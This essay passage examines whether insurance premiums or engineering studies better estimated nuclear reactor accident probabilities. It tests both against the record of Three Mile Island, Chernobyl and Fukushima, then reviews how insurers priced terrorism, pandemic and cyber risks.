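In 1981 the average liability premium was $380,000, of which about 30% went to expenses. Major accidents accounted for 99% of losses, almost entirely because of Three Mile Island, for which insurers had paid about $28 million and reserved another $50 million. All other reactor incidents together had cost them less than $350,000. The team defined a major accident as one with public claims between $25 million and the policy limit of $160 million. The average claim would be $73 million to $93 million, depending on how common the larger accidents are. Dividing the share of the premium that covered major accidents by this average gives a chance of a major accident between 1 in 277 and 1 in 353 per reactor-year.

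The same method gave results for three other policies.

| Policy | Insured event | Implied chance per reactor-year |
|---|---|---|
| Liability, commercial pool | $25–160 million in claims from the public | 1 in 353 to 1 in 277 |
| Property, commercial pool | $300 million of damage to the plant | 1 in 571 to 1 in 327 |
| Property, pool owned by utilities | $375 million of damage to the plant | 1 in 426 |
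| Replacement power, pool owned by utilities | An outage of about two and a half years | 1 in 187 |

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) cites this study as evidence that insurers put the probability of core damage at about 1 in 400 per reactor-year, fifty times the Reactor Safety Study's 1 in 20,000. That figure is within the range of these results, but none of the four policies specifically insures against core damage. The property figures come closest, because damage of $300 million would probably involve the core. The liability figures describe harm to the public, which a damaged core may not cause. The premiums also date from two years after Three Mile Island, so they can't show that insurers foresaw the accident. Denenberg testified before it happened, so his figures can be used as evidence of that.

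In 1987 Dubin and Rothwell made a similar calculation for an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence". This legal term requires a substantial release of radiation and substantial harm outside the plant. The harm threshold is met, for example, if five people die or need hospital treatment within 30 days, or if total damage reaches $5 million. The average premium had risen to $800,000. They assumed that 40% was available for claims and that such an accident would cost insurers $35 million on average:

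p = 0.4 × $800,000 / $35 million = 0.9% per reactor-year

This is 1 in 110, about thirty times the NRC's estimate of 0.03% for a core melt. The gap would probably be larger if both figures covered the same event, since a core can melt without causing much harm outside the plant. The implied chance also depends heavily on the average cost of an accident. If a typical accident used up the whole $160 million of cover, the chance would be 0.2%, or 1 in 500.

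Much of the difference between 1 in 110 and 1 in 1,700 arises because the two figures are for accidents of different sizes. Denenberg's method gives 1 in 106 for the layer ending at $5 million, the damage threshold in the legal definition that Dubin and Rothwell used.

### How much of the premium was expected loss

The main argument for trusting these figures is that insurers lose money if they charge too little. The utility-owned pools add some support. Their members insured one another, so they had no obvious reason to add a charge for profit or for bearing risk, yet their property premiums implied about the same chance of an accident as the commercial pool's. The comparison isn't exact, because a utility-owned pool could charge less beforehand if it could demand more money from its members after an accident, but could charge more because it gave refunds.

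Wood suspects that the commercial premiums did include a risk load (a charge for bearing risk), at least for the highest layers. Costlier accidents should be rarer, but the price stayed at $1,000 per million of coverage from $40 million to $95 million. If half the money left for claims was actually a risk load, the chance implied by the top layer's price would fall from 1 in 1,700 to 1 in 3,400.

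Chernick and colleagues doubted that the risk load was large. The worst single accident would have cost the commercial pool $460 million in 1980, and reinsurers abroad would have paid half. The other half would have been about 4% of a year's profits for the insurers they examined, and less than 1% of their net worth. Member companies barely mentioned Three Mile Island in their 1979 annual reports. Chernick and colleagues made no allowance for risk aversion in their calculations, although they admitted that they couldn't measure its effect. Their argument also weakens the case for trusting the premium, because a company that would hardly notice a loss has little reason to work hard to estimate its probability.

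The $1,000 price could also have been a minimum charge. According to Wood, the pools' general manager said that no company would tie up its resources for less than $1,000 per million dollars of cover. The other prices support this explanation. For the layers up to $40 million, insurers charged exactly one half, one fifth, one tenth and one twentieth of the price of the first million, and the $1,000 price breaks that pattern, as a minimum charge would. By 1998 the insurers' standard schedule went down to 2% of the first million's price, although minimum premiums still applied. In 1973, 2% would have been $650, implying a chance of 1 in 2,650. The insurers' real estimate could have been much lower still, since a minimum charge only puts an upper limit on the loss they expected.

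The round fractions suggest that the lower layers weren't separate estimates of risk either. According to Bailey and colleagues, the pool's underwriters in the 1990s used judgment to assign values to six characteristics of a reactor, including its size, location and operating history. They multiplied these values to get the price of the first million dollars of cover, then applied the same schedule of percentages to every reactor. The aim was to price reactors fairly relative to one another, which doesn't require knowing how often accidents happen.

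Pooling also meant that reactor owners couldn't shop around for liability insurance. Wood saw no sign that the pools stopped members from offering more cover, but he doubted that anyone could tell whether profits were excessive when the expected claims were so uncertain. Price cuts in the 1990s suggest that the insurers could have charged less. Reactor owners argued that claims had been low and reserves were large enough, and the insurers cut premiums by 20% in 1991 and by 15% in 1992, 1997 and 1998. The industry's annual bill fell from $75.5 million in 1990 to $41.1 million in 1998. The mutual insurance companies left the pool over these cuts and a plan to share the business with a utility-owned insurer, but they said their view of nuclear risk hadn't changed. With the average 1998 premium of $410,000, Dubin and Rothwell's formula would give a chance of 0.5% instead of 0.9%.

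Refunds also complicate the calculation. About 75% of each liability premium went into a reserve that insurers could use only for claims and the cost of handling them. After ten years, they refunded whatever was left. Dubin and Rothwell report that insurers refunded 37% of 1973 premiums in 1983, and Bailey and colleagues put the figure at 38.7%. If insurers set aside 75% of the premium and refunded 38.7%, they kept about 36% for claims. For Denenberg's top layer, that lowers the implied chance from 1 in 1,700 to about 1 in 2,750.

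Dubin and Rothwell took the modest refund as a sign of high administrative costs, so they assumed that only 40% of premiums was available for claims. In fact, the missing part of the reserve had gone to claims. Correcting this would lower their result only from 0.9% to 0.8%, because 40% is close to the 36% left after the refund.

The size of the refund depended on what had happened in the meantime. In 1978, the year before Three Mile Island, policyholders got back 71% of the premiums they had paid ten years earlier, which was nearly everything in the reserve. In 1980 they got back 20%. A large refund after a quiet decade therefore doesn't mean that insurers had thought an accident almost impossible. But the arrangement does make the premium a less precise measure of the risk they saw, because an insurer could charge too much, return the excess ten years later and keep the interest.

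These corrections reduce the gap with the Reactor Safety Study but don't close it. For the layer that includes a $25 million accident, allowing for the refund and treating half of what remains as risk load lowers the implied chance from 1 in 1,061 to about 1 in 3,400. That is still about ten times the study's 1 in 33,000.

There is no price to correct for accidents above the policy limit, because in 1973 insurers wouldn't sell more than $95 million of cover at any price. Their refusal can't be read literally as an infinite price, since that would mean a larger accident was certain, which nobody believed. Wood says existing institutions may not have allowed insurers to offer more, but adds that they had had decades to invent new arrangements and had shown no interest. The premiums therefore provide only an upper bound on the probability of larger accidents. Any accident that costs $1 billion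 also costs more than $95 million, so if the 1 in 1,700 estimate is right, a $1 billion accident can't be more likely than that.

### Inspections and the Engineering Rating Factor

Insurers also gathered their own information about individual plants. American Nuclear Insurers' *Engineering for Safety* describes onsite inspections by the pool's engineers, which supplement those of the NRC and the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the industry's own monitoring body. The pool set each plant's "Engineering Rating Factor" from its safety record. According to Dubin and Rothwell, once a reactor had run for two years, this factor could lower its premium by up to 20% or raise it by up to 30%. The factor reflected radiation exposure, significant events, the integrity of the containment building and the plant's record with regulators.

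Trout, citing research by Gudgel, reports that the factor correlates with the NRC's reports on plants and with a safety index from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. Some of the correlation with the NRC's reports is built in, because the factor is calculated partly from the plant's regulatory record. The correlation with the safety index is more impressive, because that index is usually confidential.

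This evidence suggests that insurers could tell safer plants from more dangerous ones. It is little help in judging whether they had the overall level of risk right, because doubling every premium would leave the correlations unchanged. Insurers also adjusted premiums only slightly for safety. The worst-rated plant paid at most about 1.6 times as much as the best-rated one, other things being equal, while the estimates in the 1980s engineering studies of individual plants differed by a factor of 500.

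Size and location had a much greater effect on premiums. In 1998, full cover cost $190,500 for a rural site with one reactor and $722,500 for an urban site with several. Some of that difference reflects the damage an accident would do, so a high premium doesn't necessarily indicate a high chance of an accident. Chernick and colleagues give the example of the highest liability premium in 1981, $750,000. If a major accident would cost an average of $73 million, that premium implies a chance of 1 in 140. But a reactor with such a high premium was probably near many people and valuable property, where a major accident could easily use up the full $160 million. In that case, the implied chance is 1 in 308, close to the figure for an average reactor.

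### What the liability cap is worth

Economists have also used these premiums to estimate the cost of insuring reactors without a liability cap. The economist Anthony Heyes argues in the magazine Regulation (2002) that the cap is a subsidy even if the damages from an accident never exceed it. If the government paid for someone's car insurance, that person would benefit whether or not they crashed.

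Heyes knew of only two formal attempts to calculate the value of this subsidy. In 1990 Dubin and Rothwell extrapolated from the premiums for private cover and estimated the subsidy at up to $33 million per reactor per year, in 2001 dollars. In 1998 Heyes and Catherine Liston-Heyes found that Dubin and Rothwell had misinterpreted the insurance arrangements. Correcting the mistake reduced the estimates by a factor of about ten.

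Even so, Heyes doesn't think his own number is closer to the truth. Both calculations assume that someone at the insurance company knows the real probabilities and has set the premium to match. Heyes says no one does, and calls this "symmetric ignorance". There was little independent evidence to show which estimate was better. When the City of Toronto and others challenged a similar cap in a Canadian court in the 1990s, their expert witness had no estimate for Canada and cited Dubin and Rothwell's.

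Heyes guessed that the subsidy could be anywhere from 0.5 to 30 cents per kilowatt-hour. An 850-megawatt reactor running 70% of the time produces about 5 billion kilowatt-hours a year, so Dubin and Rothwell's highest figure, $33 million, would be about 0.6 cents per kilowatt-hour, close to the bottom of that range. The corrected figure, a tenth as large, would be about 0.06 cents, far below the range.

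The results vary so much partly because most of the uninsured damage lies far beyond the range that insurers priced. Suppose Denenberg's figure of 1 in 1,724 is right for a $95 million accident, and the worst possible accident costs $100 billion. If accidents become ten times rarer with each tenfold increase in damage, the expected loss above the $560 million cap is about $290,000 per reactor per year. If they become only about three times rarer, the expected loss is $3.3 million. The 1973 premiums can't show which rate is closer to the truth, because no insurer had priced any accident above $95 million.

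## Both nuclear estimates tested against reactor experience

On March 28, 1979, the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island lost its cooling water and partly melted. US commercial reactors had by then run for about 500 reactor-years. The accident allowed a first check of the engineers' estimate and the insurers' prices, and the insurers' prices fit the record better. About 4,500 reactor-years have followed in the US without a second melted core, and the engineers' estimate fits that longer record better.

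### The test at 500 reactor-years

Wood measured the accident by its cost to the public, which he put at $25 million in settled claims. The Reactor Safety Study implied an accident that costly once in 33,000 reactor-years. At that rate, the chance of at least one within 500 reactor-years is 1.5%. The insurers' 1973 price for the same layer of cover implied one in 1,061 reactor-years, which gives a 38% chance. Wood concluded that the accident made the study's estimate implausible. He thought the insurers had underestimated the risk by only a factor of two, since one accident in 500 reactor-years is about twice their implied rate.

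The factor of two deserves little weight, because Wood stopped the count at the accident. Dividing one by the reactor-years up to the first accident gives a rate that is too high whenever the accident comes sooner than average, which has a 63% chance. There is a 9.5% chance that the rate is at least ten times too high. The 1.5% figure doesn't have this problem, because it is the chance of an accident coming so early.

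The insurers later expected to pay about $78 million, which moves the accident into their next layer of cover, where the implied chance was 1 in 1,724. That makes their error a factor of about three. The kind of damage matters more than the size of the claims. The Reactor Safety Study calculated damage from escaping radioactivity, and very little escaped at Three Mile Island. Much of the money probably compensated people for evacuation and disruption, which a liability policy covers, so the insurers were pricing a wider set of accidents than the study's damage figures described.

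It is also unclear what a $25 million accident implies about the frequency of $1 billion accidents. Wood extended the result in two ways, and one accident is not enough to tell which is right. In the first, he used the study's own ratio of 30 smaller accidents to each larger one, and counted Three Mile Island as one-thirtieth of a large accident. This raised his crude upper estimate for large accidents by just 3%. In the second, he assumed that the study had understated the frequency of accidents of every size by the same factor, 66, which gave figures close to the Union of Concerned Scientists' corrections.

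Counting core melts avoids having to assess damage. The study's estimate of 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year implies 0.025 expected melts in 500 reactor-years. The figure of 1 in 400 that Trout takes from the insurers' 1981 premiums implies 1.25. One melt occurred, which is about 15 times as likely under the insurers' figure, although those premiums were set after the accident.

### Counting near misses

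The NRC also looked for evidence in precursors, which are lesser events that complete part of the path to a catastrophe, such as a loss of cooling water that operators reverse in time. The agency set up its Accident Sequence Precursor program in the summer of 1979, after a 1978 recommendation, according to the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004).

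For each precursor, analysts take the failures that occurred as given and use event trees to estimate the chance that the remaining safeguards would have failed too. This is the event's conditional core damage probability, p. Adding these up and dividing by the reactor-years observed gives an accident rate:

rate = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / T

An actual core melt counts as 1. Ten events in 500 reactor-years, each with a 1 in 100 chance of ending in core damage, would give 0.1/500, or 1 in 5,000 per reactor-year, even though no core was damaged. The method therefore gets some information from a record with no accidents, but it needs an engineering model to supply each event's probability.

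The program's first report, published in 1982, covered 1969 to 1979. The NRC's analysts identified 169 precursors and judged 52 of them significant, meaning that p was at least 1 in 1,000. The NRC's *RPA Meeting Minutes* (1983) describe how the analysts estimated the chance that a safety function would fail. They rated the severity of each recorded failure by the chance that operators couldn't fix it in time, added up the ratings and divided by the estimated number of times the function had been needed. When the precursors didn't provide a number, the analysts used other estimates, including some from the Reactor Safety Study, so the two studies are not fully independent.

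The NRC (1982) told its licensing boards that the result was between 1.7 and 4.5 severe accidents per 1,000 reactor-years. That is 1 in 590 to 1 in 220 per reactor-year, or 34 to 90 times the Reactor Safety Study's figure, and the insurers' 1 in 400 falls within the range. Three Mile Island, the 1975 cable fire at Browns Ferry, and a 1978 instrument failure at Rancho Seco in California contributed heavily to the result. Three Mile Island alone adds about 2 per 1,000, since it was one accident in 500 reactor-years. The study period ended with the year of the Three Mile Island accident, so the result has the same upward bias as Wood's 1 in 500.

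An industry team assembled by the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations reworked the most important sequences and concluded that the report had overestimated the rate by a factor of thirty. Dividing by thirty gives 6 to 15 per 100,000 reactor-years, and the lower end is close to the Reactor Safety Study's 5. But the NRC (1983) noted that the team had counted reactor-years into 1982 without adding any precursors from 1979 to 1982, which automatically lowers the rate. The team also gave plants credit for repairs made after Three Mile Island. Those repairs belong in an estimate of the risk in 1982, but an estimate that includes them can't show that the mid-1970s estimates were right at the time.

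The industry team had a stronger case when it complained that the NRC's event trees didn't reflect the equipment plants really had. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Accident Sequence Precursors for Nuclear Reactors* reports that the program's analysts reviewed 63,005 events and conditions from 1969 to 2005 and found only 26 with a p above 1 in 1,000. The first report had put 52 at or above that level for the first eleven years alone, so later analysis must have lowered the estimates for at least half of them.

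Those totals also depend mostly on a few events. Three had a p above 1 in 10. The others add up to less than 0.6 even with each at the top of its bracket, while Three Mile Island alone adds 1. The Browns Ferry fire, which both groups of analysts had studied, is another of the three. A p of 1 in 10 spread over 500 reactor-years adds 2 in 10,000 per reactor-year, which is twenty times the Reactor Safety Study's estimate for all such fires.

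### The 1992 study

Trout writes that a 1992 study "demonstrates" that the insurers' numbers had been more accurate than the engineers'. The study, *Status Report on Changes in the Probability of a Core Damage Accident* (Taylor, 1992), is a short NRC staff report on precursors, written for the agency's chairman. He had been visiting plants and hearing complaints about rising costs, and he asked how the chance of a core melt had changed since the 1970s.

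The staff added up the conditional core damage probabilities for each year from 1969 to 1990, except 1982 and 1983, for which the analysis wasn't ready, and divided each total by that year's reactor-years. The 1979 total was 1.05, nearly all of it from Three Mile Island, although the staff identified 34 precursors that year. Browns Ferry made up 93% of the 1975 total, and Rancho Seco made up 86% of the 1978 total. Nothing comparable happened in the 1980s, and the totals fell sharply.

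The report contains no comparison with insurance premiums or the Reactor Safety Study. Taylor was confident about the downward trend but warned that the absolute level had "large uncertainties". The staff had used generic event trees and failure rates for many plants, and left out earthquakes, floods and high winds. They were still working out whether they could use precursors to estimate the industry's actual risk.

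Even taken at face value, the numbers support Trout only for the 1970s, and mainly because of the accident that Wood had already used. From 1984 to 1990, no annual total exceeded 0.022. With roughly a hundred reactors running, that is at most 2 or 3 in 10,000 per reactor-year, about a tenth of 1 in 400 and about five times 1 in 20,000.

### Five thousand reactor-years

US light-water reactors had run for 3,839 reactor-years by 2014, according to *Beware of the Assumptions*, a talk Apostolakis (2014) gave as an NRC commissioner. About 95 reactors have operated since then, so the total is now around 5,000 reactor-years. Three Mile Island is still the only US light-water reactor whose core has been damaged. The table shows how well constant rates of 1 in 400 and 1 in 20,000 explain exactly one core melt at three points in the record.

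| US reactor-years | Melts expected at 1 in 400 | Melts expected at 1 in 20,000 | Chance of exactly one at 1 in 400 | Chance of exactly one at 1 in 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 (1979) | 1.25 | 0.025 | 36% | 2.4% |
| 1,600 (about 1991) | 4 | 0.08 | 7% | 7% |
| 5,000 (2026) | 12.5 | 0.25 | 0.005% | 19% |

The two figures fit the record equally well at about 1,600 reactor-years, which the US fleet reached around the time of Taylor's report. The record now favors the engineers' figure of 1 in 20,000 by about 4,000 to 1, but that figure could still be wrong. One melt in 5,000 reactor-years suggests a rate four times higher, and there are too few data to rule out either rate.

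This comparison assumes that the rate stayed constant, but there are good reasons to doubt that. After Three Mile Island, the NRC required changes to auxiliary feedwater systems, which Taylor reports became 5 to 100 times more reliable. Plants also had to connect the cooling for their main pump seals to emergency diesel power, so that losing the grid would no longer threaten the seals. Operators got clearer control rooms, simulator training, and emergency procedures they could follow without first diagnosing the problem. Automatic shutdowns, each of which can start an accident, fell to about 1.6 per reactor in 1990. Taylor's staff said they couldn't prove that these changes caused the improvement, but they found that precursors with a high p had disappeared while minor ones continued at much the same rate. Changes in reporting rules probably wouldn't produce that pattern.

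The insurers could have been right about the reactors of the 1970s and the engineers about later ones. Suppose the meltdown rate was 1 in 400 per reactor-year for the first 500 reactor-years and 1 in 20,000 after that. The chance of one meltdown in the first period and none in the second is then 29%, compared with 2% if the rate was 1 in 20,000 throughout. But this comparison favors the two-rate explanation, which was designed to fit the data. The timing of the meltdown adds only a little support, because at any constant rate, a single meltdown in 5,000 reactor-years has a 1 in 10 chance of falling in the first 500.

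Reactors have run for 4,500 reactor-years without core damage since 1979. That record makes a current rate above about 1 in 1,500 per reactor-year hard to believe, but 1 in 2,000 and 1 in 200,000 are both still possible.

The other assumption is that both figures describe core damage, which none of the insurance policies specifically covered. Engineering studies also differ in what they count. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission says that core damage is less severe than core melt, and that at Three Mile Island about 40 minutes passed between the first uncovering of the fuel and the first melting. Some analysts treat the two as equivalent because they expect few accidents to stop in between. The choice of definition barely affects the count of past US accidents, since Three Mile Island qualifies under every definition, but it affects the rate each estimate should have predicted.

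Insurers' prices have stayed high relative to the accident record. In 2025 a site with one reactor paid an average of $1.1 million for $500 million of liability cover. If 58% of that premium is available for claims, as Denenberg assumed in 1973, it would pay for an accident that used up the whole limit once in about 780 years. At that rate, 95 such reactors would have one about every eight years. Allowing for refunds lengthens the interval to about thirteen years, but no US reactor accident since 1979 has led to public claims close to that scale. A large part of today's premium therefore probably covers something other than expected loss.

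### The accident that was not an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence"

Dubin and Rothwell's 1987 estimate, a 0.9% chance per reactor-year of an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence", fits reactor experience much worse. With 100 reactors, it would mean nearly one occurrence a year, or about 35 since the estimate was published.

The NRC has never declared an extraordinary nuclear occurrence, which would let people claim compensation without proving that anyone was negligent. Its *Determination* (1980) explains why even Three Mile Island didn't qualify. NRC staff calculated the dose to an imaginary person who always moved to wherever the radiation was strongest, and even that dose was between 4 and 25 times below the legal thresholds. The highest dose anyone received was probably about 75 millirem, while the threshold for people is hundreds of times higher, in the tens of rems. Since the accident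 failed the radiation test, the commissioners didn't rule on whether the financial damage was substantial. One of them, Victor Gilinsky, thought the criteria reflected an outdated and overly relaxed view of acceptable doses.

The insurers still had to pay tens of millions of dollars. Dubin and Rothwell had attributed all the money available for claims to one legally defined event, but the policies also covered accidents that fell short of it. Even as the chance of any accident that costs insurers about $35 million, 0.9% is too high. At that rate, 5,000 reactor-years should have produced 45 such accidents, and there has been one. If each accident uses up the full $160 million of cover then available, their formula gives 0.2%. That would still mean about eight accidents since 1987, and the chance of seeing none would be about 1 in 2,400.

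### Chernobyl and Fukushima

The worldwide record is more than four times as long. Devanney, in *The Probability of Exceeding the NRA Insurance Cap*, puts it at about 22,500 reactor-years. It includes two accidents far worse than Three Mile Island. In 1986 a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine, and in 2011 three reactors melted down at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan after a tsunami disabled their cooling.

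An estimate of 1 in 400 implies 56 damaged cores, far more than anyone has counted. The Reactor Safety Study's estimate of 1 in 20,000 implies 1.1. Whether the record contradicts the study's estimate depends on whether Fukushima counts as one event or three, as *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) also notes. If it counts as one, there have been three accidents, and the estimate is still tenable because it gives a 10% chance of three or more. If it counts as three, there have been five damaged cores, and the chance of five or more is only 0.6%.

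The second calculation is misleading because the Poisson formula treats the three Fukushima reactors as if they had failed independently. Counting cores gives the right average rate per reactor, since three reactors were lost. But the tsunami caused a single site-level common-cause failure, which provides roughly as much information about how often accidents happen as any other single accident. The range of uncertainty should therefore be wider than the formula gives.

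The result also depends on the date of the calculation. Just after Fukushima, the world had about 14,500 reactor-years of experience. At the engineers' estimate of 1 accident in 20,000 reactor-years, the chance of three or more accidents by then was 3.7%, so a statistician using the usual 5% standard would have rejected the estimate in 2011. The same statistician would not reject it today, though the only new evidence is fifteen years without an accident.

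Several researchers published estimates soon after Fukushima, when this bias was strongest. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission collected those by Cochran, by Gallucci, by Kaiser, and by Lelieveld, Kunkel and Lawrence. All of these researchers started by dividing the number of accidents by reactor-years, although Gallucci also used accident precursors.

| Estimate | Events counted | Rate per 10,000 reactor-years |
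|---|---|---|
| Cochran, 2011 | 11 damaged reactors, including early and experimental ones | 8 |
| Cochran, 2011, for reactors of the Fukushima type | 3 reactors at Fukushima | 20 |
| Cochran, 2012 | 6 damaged reactors | 4 |
| Kaiser, 2012 | Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, and Fukushima as one accident | 2 |
| Lelieveld and colleagues, 2012 | Chernobyl and 3 reactors at Fukushima | 2 |
| Gallucci, 2012 | 6 damaged reactors, plus US precursors | 1 for inland US sites, 3 for coastal sites worldwide |

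The results differ by a factor of twenty, mostly because the counts include different accidents and reactors. Cochran's first list goes back to the Sodium Reactor Experiment, a small test reactor in California, and includes Fermi 1, a sodium-cooled reactor near Detroit. Neither resembles the plants the Reactor Safety Study modeled. The highest figure comes from dividing the three Fukushima reactors by 1,900 reactor-years of operation by similar boiling water reactors. Peach Bottom belongs to this group, so the comparison is relevant to the 1975 study. But choosing a group because an accident has just happened in it makes the group look more dangerous than it is.

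Trout also cites Cochran's 2011 estimate in support of the insurers, and it is stronger evidence for them than the NRC study. If the true rate is 8 in 10,000, as Cochran estimated, the insurers' 1 in 400 is about three times too high and the engineers' 1 in 20,000 is sixteen times too low. Cochran's 2012 count roughly halves the rate, which makes the two estimates almost equally wrong, and by Kaiser's figure the engineers' estimate is closer.

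Including smaller accidents is another way to get more out of the record. *Exploring the limits* uses 99 events at nuclear facilities between 1952 and 2009, which researchers had gathered from archives and press reports with cost estimates. In these data, very large losses are more common relative to small ones than engineering studies predict. Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette went further in *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015), where a "dragon king" is an event so extreme that it doesn't fit the pattern of smaller ones. They avoided the official severity scale for nuclear accidents, partly because the International Atomic Energy Agency publishes no historical database of its ratings. Their collection has more than three times as many accidents as studies that rely on the scale alone. A larger sample makes the statistics steadier, but the estimated frequency of the worst accidents then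 depends on an assumed relationship between small accidents and large ones, which was also the weak point in Wood's extrapolation.

### Whether unlike reactors can be pooled

Engineers have mostly objected that these estimates treat all reactors as interchangeable, an assumption statisticians call exchangeability. Apostolakis illustrates the problem with an astronaut about to fly a mission after five similar ones, one of which failed. Dividing failures by missions gives 1 in 5 regardless of which mission failed. But the astronaut may have reason to think that engineers fixed the fault if the first mission failed and the next four succeeded, and should be worried if the fifth failed.

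He makes the same point with US presidents. Four were assassinated in 211 years, so the historical rate is 1.9% a year, nearly fifty times a firefighter's chance of dying on the job. Few people would use that number for a modern president, who has far better protection than Lincoln had.

For US reactors, Apostolakis calculated a statistical mean of 2.6 core-damage accidents per 10,000 reactor-years, with a range from 0.14 to 7.8. Probabilistic risk assessments of 61 reactors gave a mean of 0.47, close to the 0.5 that the Reactor Safety Study had estimated for a different fleet almost forty years earlier. The statistical mean is more than five times as high as the 0.47 from the risk assessments, but 0.47 is well within the statistical range. At that rate, the chance of at least one accident in the 3,839 reactor-years he counted was 17%.

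Differences between plants are large. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission reports estimates from 4 to 80 per million reactor-years for US boiling water reactors alone. It argues that a worldwide average is no use for deciding whether a particular plant needs a new pump, and that much of the record predates expensive repairs at the plants. When the agency eventually analyzed the precursors from 1982 and 1983, it also cautioned that later changes at the plants might have made some of those events much less likely, or impossible.

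However, this argument could defend the engineering estimates against any accident record. Regulators respond to every serious accident, so one can always say that the last one happened to a plant that no longer exists in that form. US plants, for example, received new equipment and rules after Three Mile Island and again after Fukushima. Excluding each accident once its cause has been fixed would leave a count of zero, however many accidents there had been. The full record is still evidence of how often accidents come from causes that nobody had yet fixed.

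Engineering studies also rely on pooling. They use failure rates for pumps and generators from many plants, and the Reactor Safety Study applied its results for two reactors to a hundred. Pooling components is easier to defend because there are more failures to check and the parts are more alike, but it doesn't cover how failed parts interact to cause an accident. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission accepts a limited role for the worldwide figures, since a large gap between them and the engineering estimates, together with knowledge of how the accidents unfolded, can prompt analysts to reexamine their models.

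Operating experience provides almost no test of the estimates for the newest reactors. Engineering estimates for these designs range from 0.04 to 2 core-damage accidents per million reactor-years. Even at the top of that range, a fleet the size of today's, about 420 reactors, would be expected to have one accident in about 1,200 years.

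## Insurance prices for terrorism, pandemics, cyberattacks and storms

Only one accident has seriously tested the prices that US nuclear insurers charge. Insurers in several other markets have faced major disasters since 2000, so their prices are easier to judge. Some had charged enough for the risk of such a disaster, and others had charged nothing for it.

### Terrorism

Before September 11, 2001, US commercial policies normally covered terrorism at no extra cost, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act (TRIA)* (2026). A probability inferred from that price would have been zero. Earlier attacks in the US and elsewhere had cost hundreds of millions of dollars, but Trout reports that US insurers barely reacted to them. The September 11 attacks cost insurers $32.5 billion, more than any previous event.

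Warren Buffett's company Berkshire Hathaway, which owned the reinsurer General Re, expected to pay about $2.3 billion of that. In a letter to shareholders that November, quoted in Insurance Journal's *Warren Buffett Explains $679M Loss, Gives Shareholders Update* (2001), he wrote that Berkshire and the rest of the industry had covered terrorism without charging for it.

Some customers had been paying for terrorism cover separately. Knorr (2001), then Chicago's chief financial officer, told a Senate committee in *Prepared Statement of Walter K. Knorr* how the price changed at the city's two airports, O'Hare and Midway. The last row of the table shows the premium divided by the cover, which is the probability of a full claim at which the insurer would break even before expenses.

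| War and terrorism liability | Before the attacks | Quote after the attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Annual premium | $125,000 | $6.95 million |
| Cover | $750 million | $150 million |
| Price per $1,000 of cover | $0.17 | $46.33 |
| Break-even chance per year | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 22 |

The price per dollar of cover rose 278-fold within weeks. The new price is unlikely to have been mostly expected loss. Knorr said that several other major airports had received equally high quotes. If twenty airports each had a 1 in 22 annual chance of a full claim, there would be about one such claim a year. The US government has run a terrorism insurance program since 2002 and has never certified an attack under it, although $5 million of insured damage is enough to qualify. Better security may explain part of that record. The record is consistent with the old price of 1 in 6,000, but also with a price several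 times higher.

Prices also rose for cover that had little to do with terrorism. New York's Metropolitan Transportation Authority, which runs the city's subways, could get only a third of its former property cover at three times the cost, according to CFO magazine. That is nine times as much per dollar of cover, although the attacks hadn't made fires and floods nine times more likely. According to Trout, insurers charged more and offered less for all kinds of cover because the attacks had depleted their capital.

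Congress responded in 2002 by requiring insurers to offer terrorism cover and promising to share the losses. Once the industry's losses in a year pass $200 million, the government pays 80% of each insurer's losses above a deductible. It charges insurers no premium but can recover the money through a surcharge on commercial policies.

The Federal Insurance Office's *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026) estimates that insurers, excluding those owned by their policyholders, earned $64.1 billion in terrorism premiums from 2003 to 2025. They have paid nothing for certified attacks, but this doesn't show that they overcharged. The September 11 attacks cost insurers about $59 billion in 2024 dollars. Ignoring expenses, inflation and the government's share, the premiums would cover one attack of that size every 21 years. If attacks happened at that rate, there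 would still be a 33% chance of none in 23 years.

Insurers now charge more for terrorism cover where they judge the risk to be higher. In workers' compensation insurance, where prices are based partly on computer models of attacks, the terrorism charge in 2025 ranged from 0.3% of the premium in Vermont to 19% in Washington, DC. Like the safety ratings in nuclear insurance, this variation is evidence that insurers can rank risks, which is easier than estimating the overall level of risk correctly. The Congressional Research Service reports that 30% to 35% of terrorism cover still carries no specific charge.

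### Pandemics

COVID-19 affected some kinds of insurance much more than others. Life insurers had planned for pandemics, using historical epidemics and epidemiological models to estimate extra deaths. European solvency rules also required them to hold capital against a pandemic. Trout concludes that they came through fairly well.

Business-interruption insurance, which replaces income when a company can't operate, did badly. The property insurers that usually sell it hadn't foreseen long lockdowns or the supply-chain failures that followed. Many also thought their policies excluded pandemics, until courts ruled that the wording didn't.

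In 2019, an analyst could therefore have reached very different estimates of the chance of a pandemic from prices in the two markets. Life insurance prices reflected a model of how often pandemics occur and how many people they kill. Business-interruption prices contained almost no information about pandemics, because the insurers hadn't intended to cover them.

### Cyberattacks

Trout thinks cyber insurers have priced catastrophes fairly well. His evidence is the loss ratio, which is claims divided by premiums. Insurers typically aim for 40% to 60%, and he treats a ratio above 90% as a sign of underpricing or unexpectedly high claims.

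The main test came in 2017, when two pieces of malware, WannaCry and NotPetya, spread around the world. NotPetya, which the Russian government released, destroyed data at hundreds of organizations and did an estimated $10 billion of damage. WannaCry cost insurers about $60 million, and NotPetya cost them about $3 billion. Yet the loss ratio for cyber insurance that year was 32.4%, lower than in previous years, and premiums stayed stable until 2019.

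Cyber insurance didn't cover most of NotPetya's cost, however. Verisk's *Could NotPetya’s Tail Be Growing?*, written in 2019 by the insurance data company's catastrophe team, estimates that about 85% fell on property policies that didn't explicitly cover cyberattacks. Insurers call this "silent cyber". Artemis' *Merck & silent cyber impacts drove Petya industry loss* puts the total at nearly $3.3 billion and the silent share at about 90%. The drug company Merck accounted for roughly $2 billion, of which its cyber policy paid only $250 million.

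Cyber insurers paid for only a small part of the losses, so the 32.4% loss ratio is weak evidence that they had priced such an attack correctly. Property insurers paid for most of the losses, though they hadn't meant to cover such attacks. Some refused to pay, arguing that their policies excluded acts of war (Carnegie Endowment, 2020).

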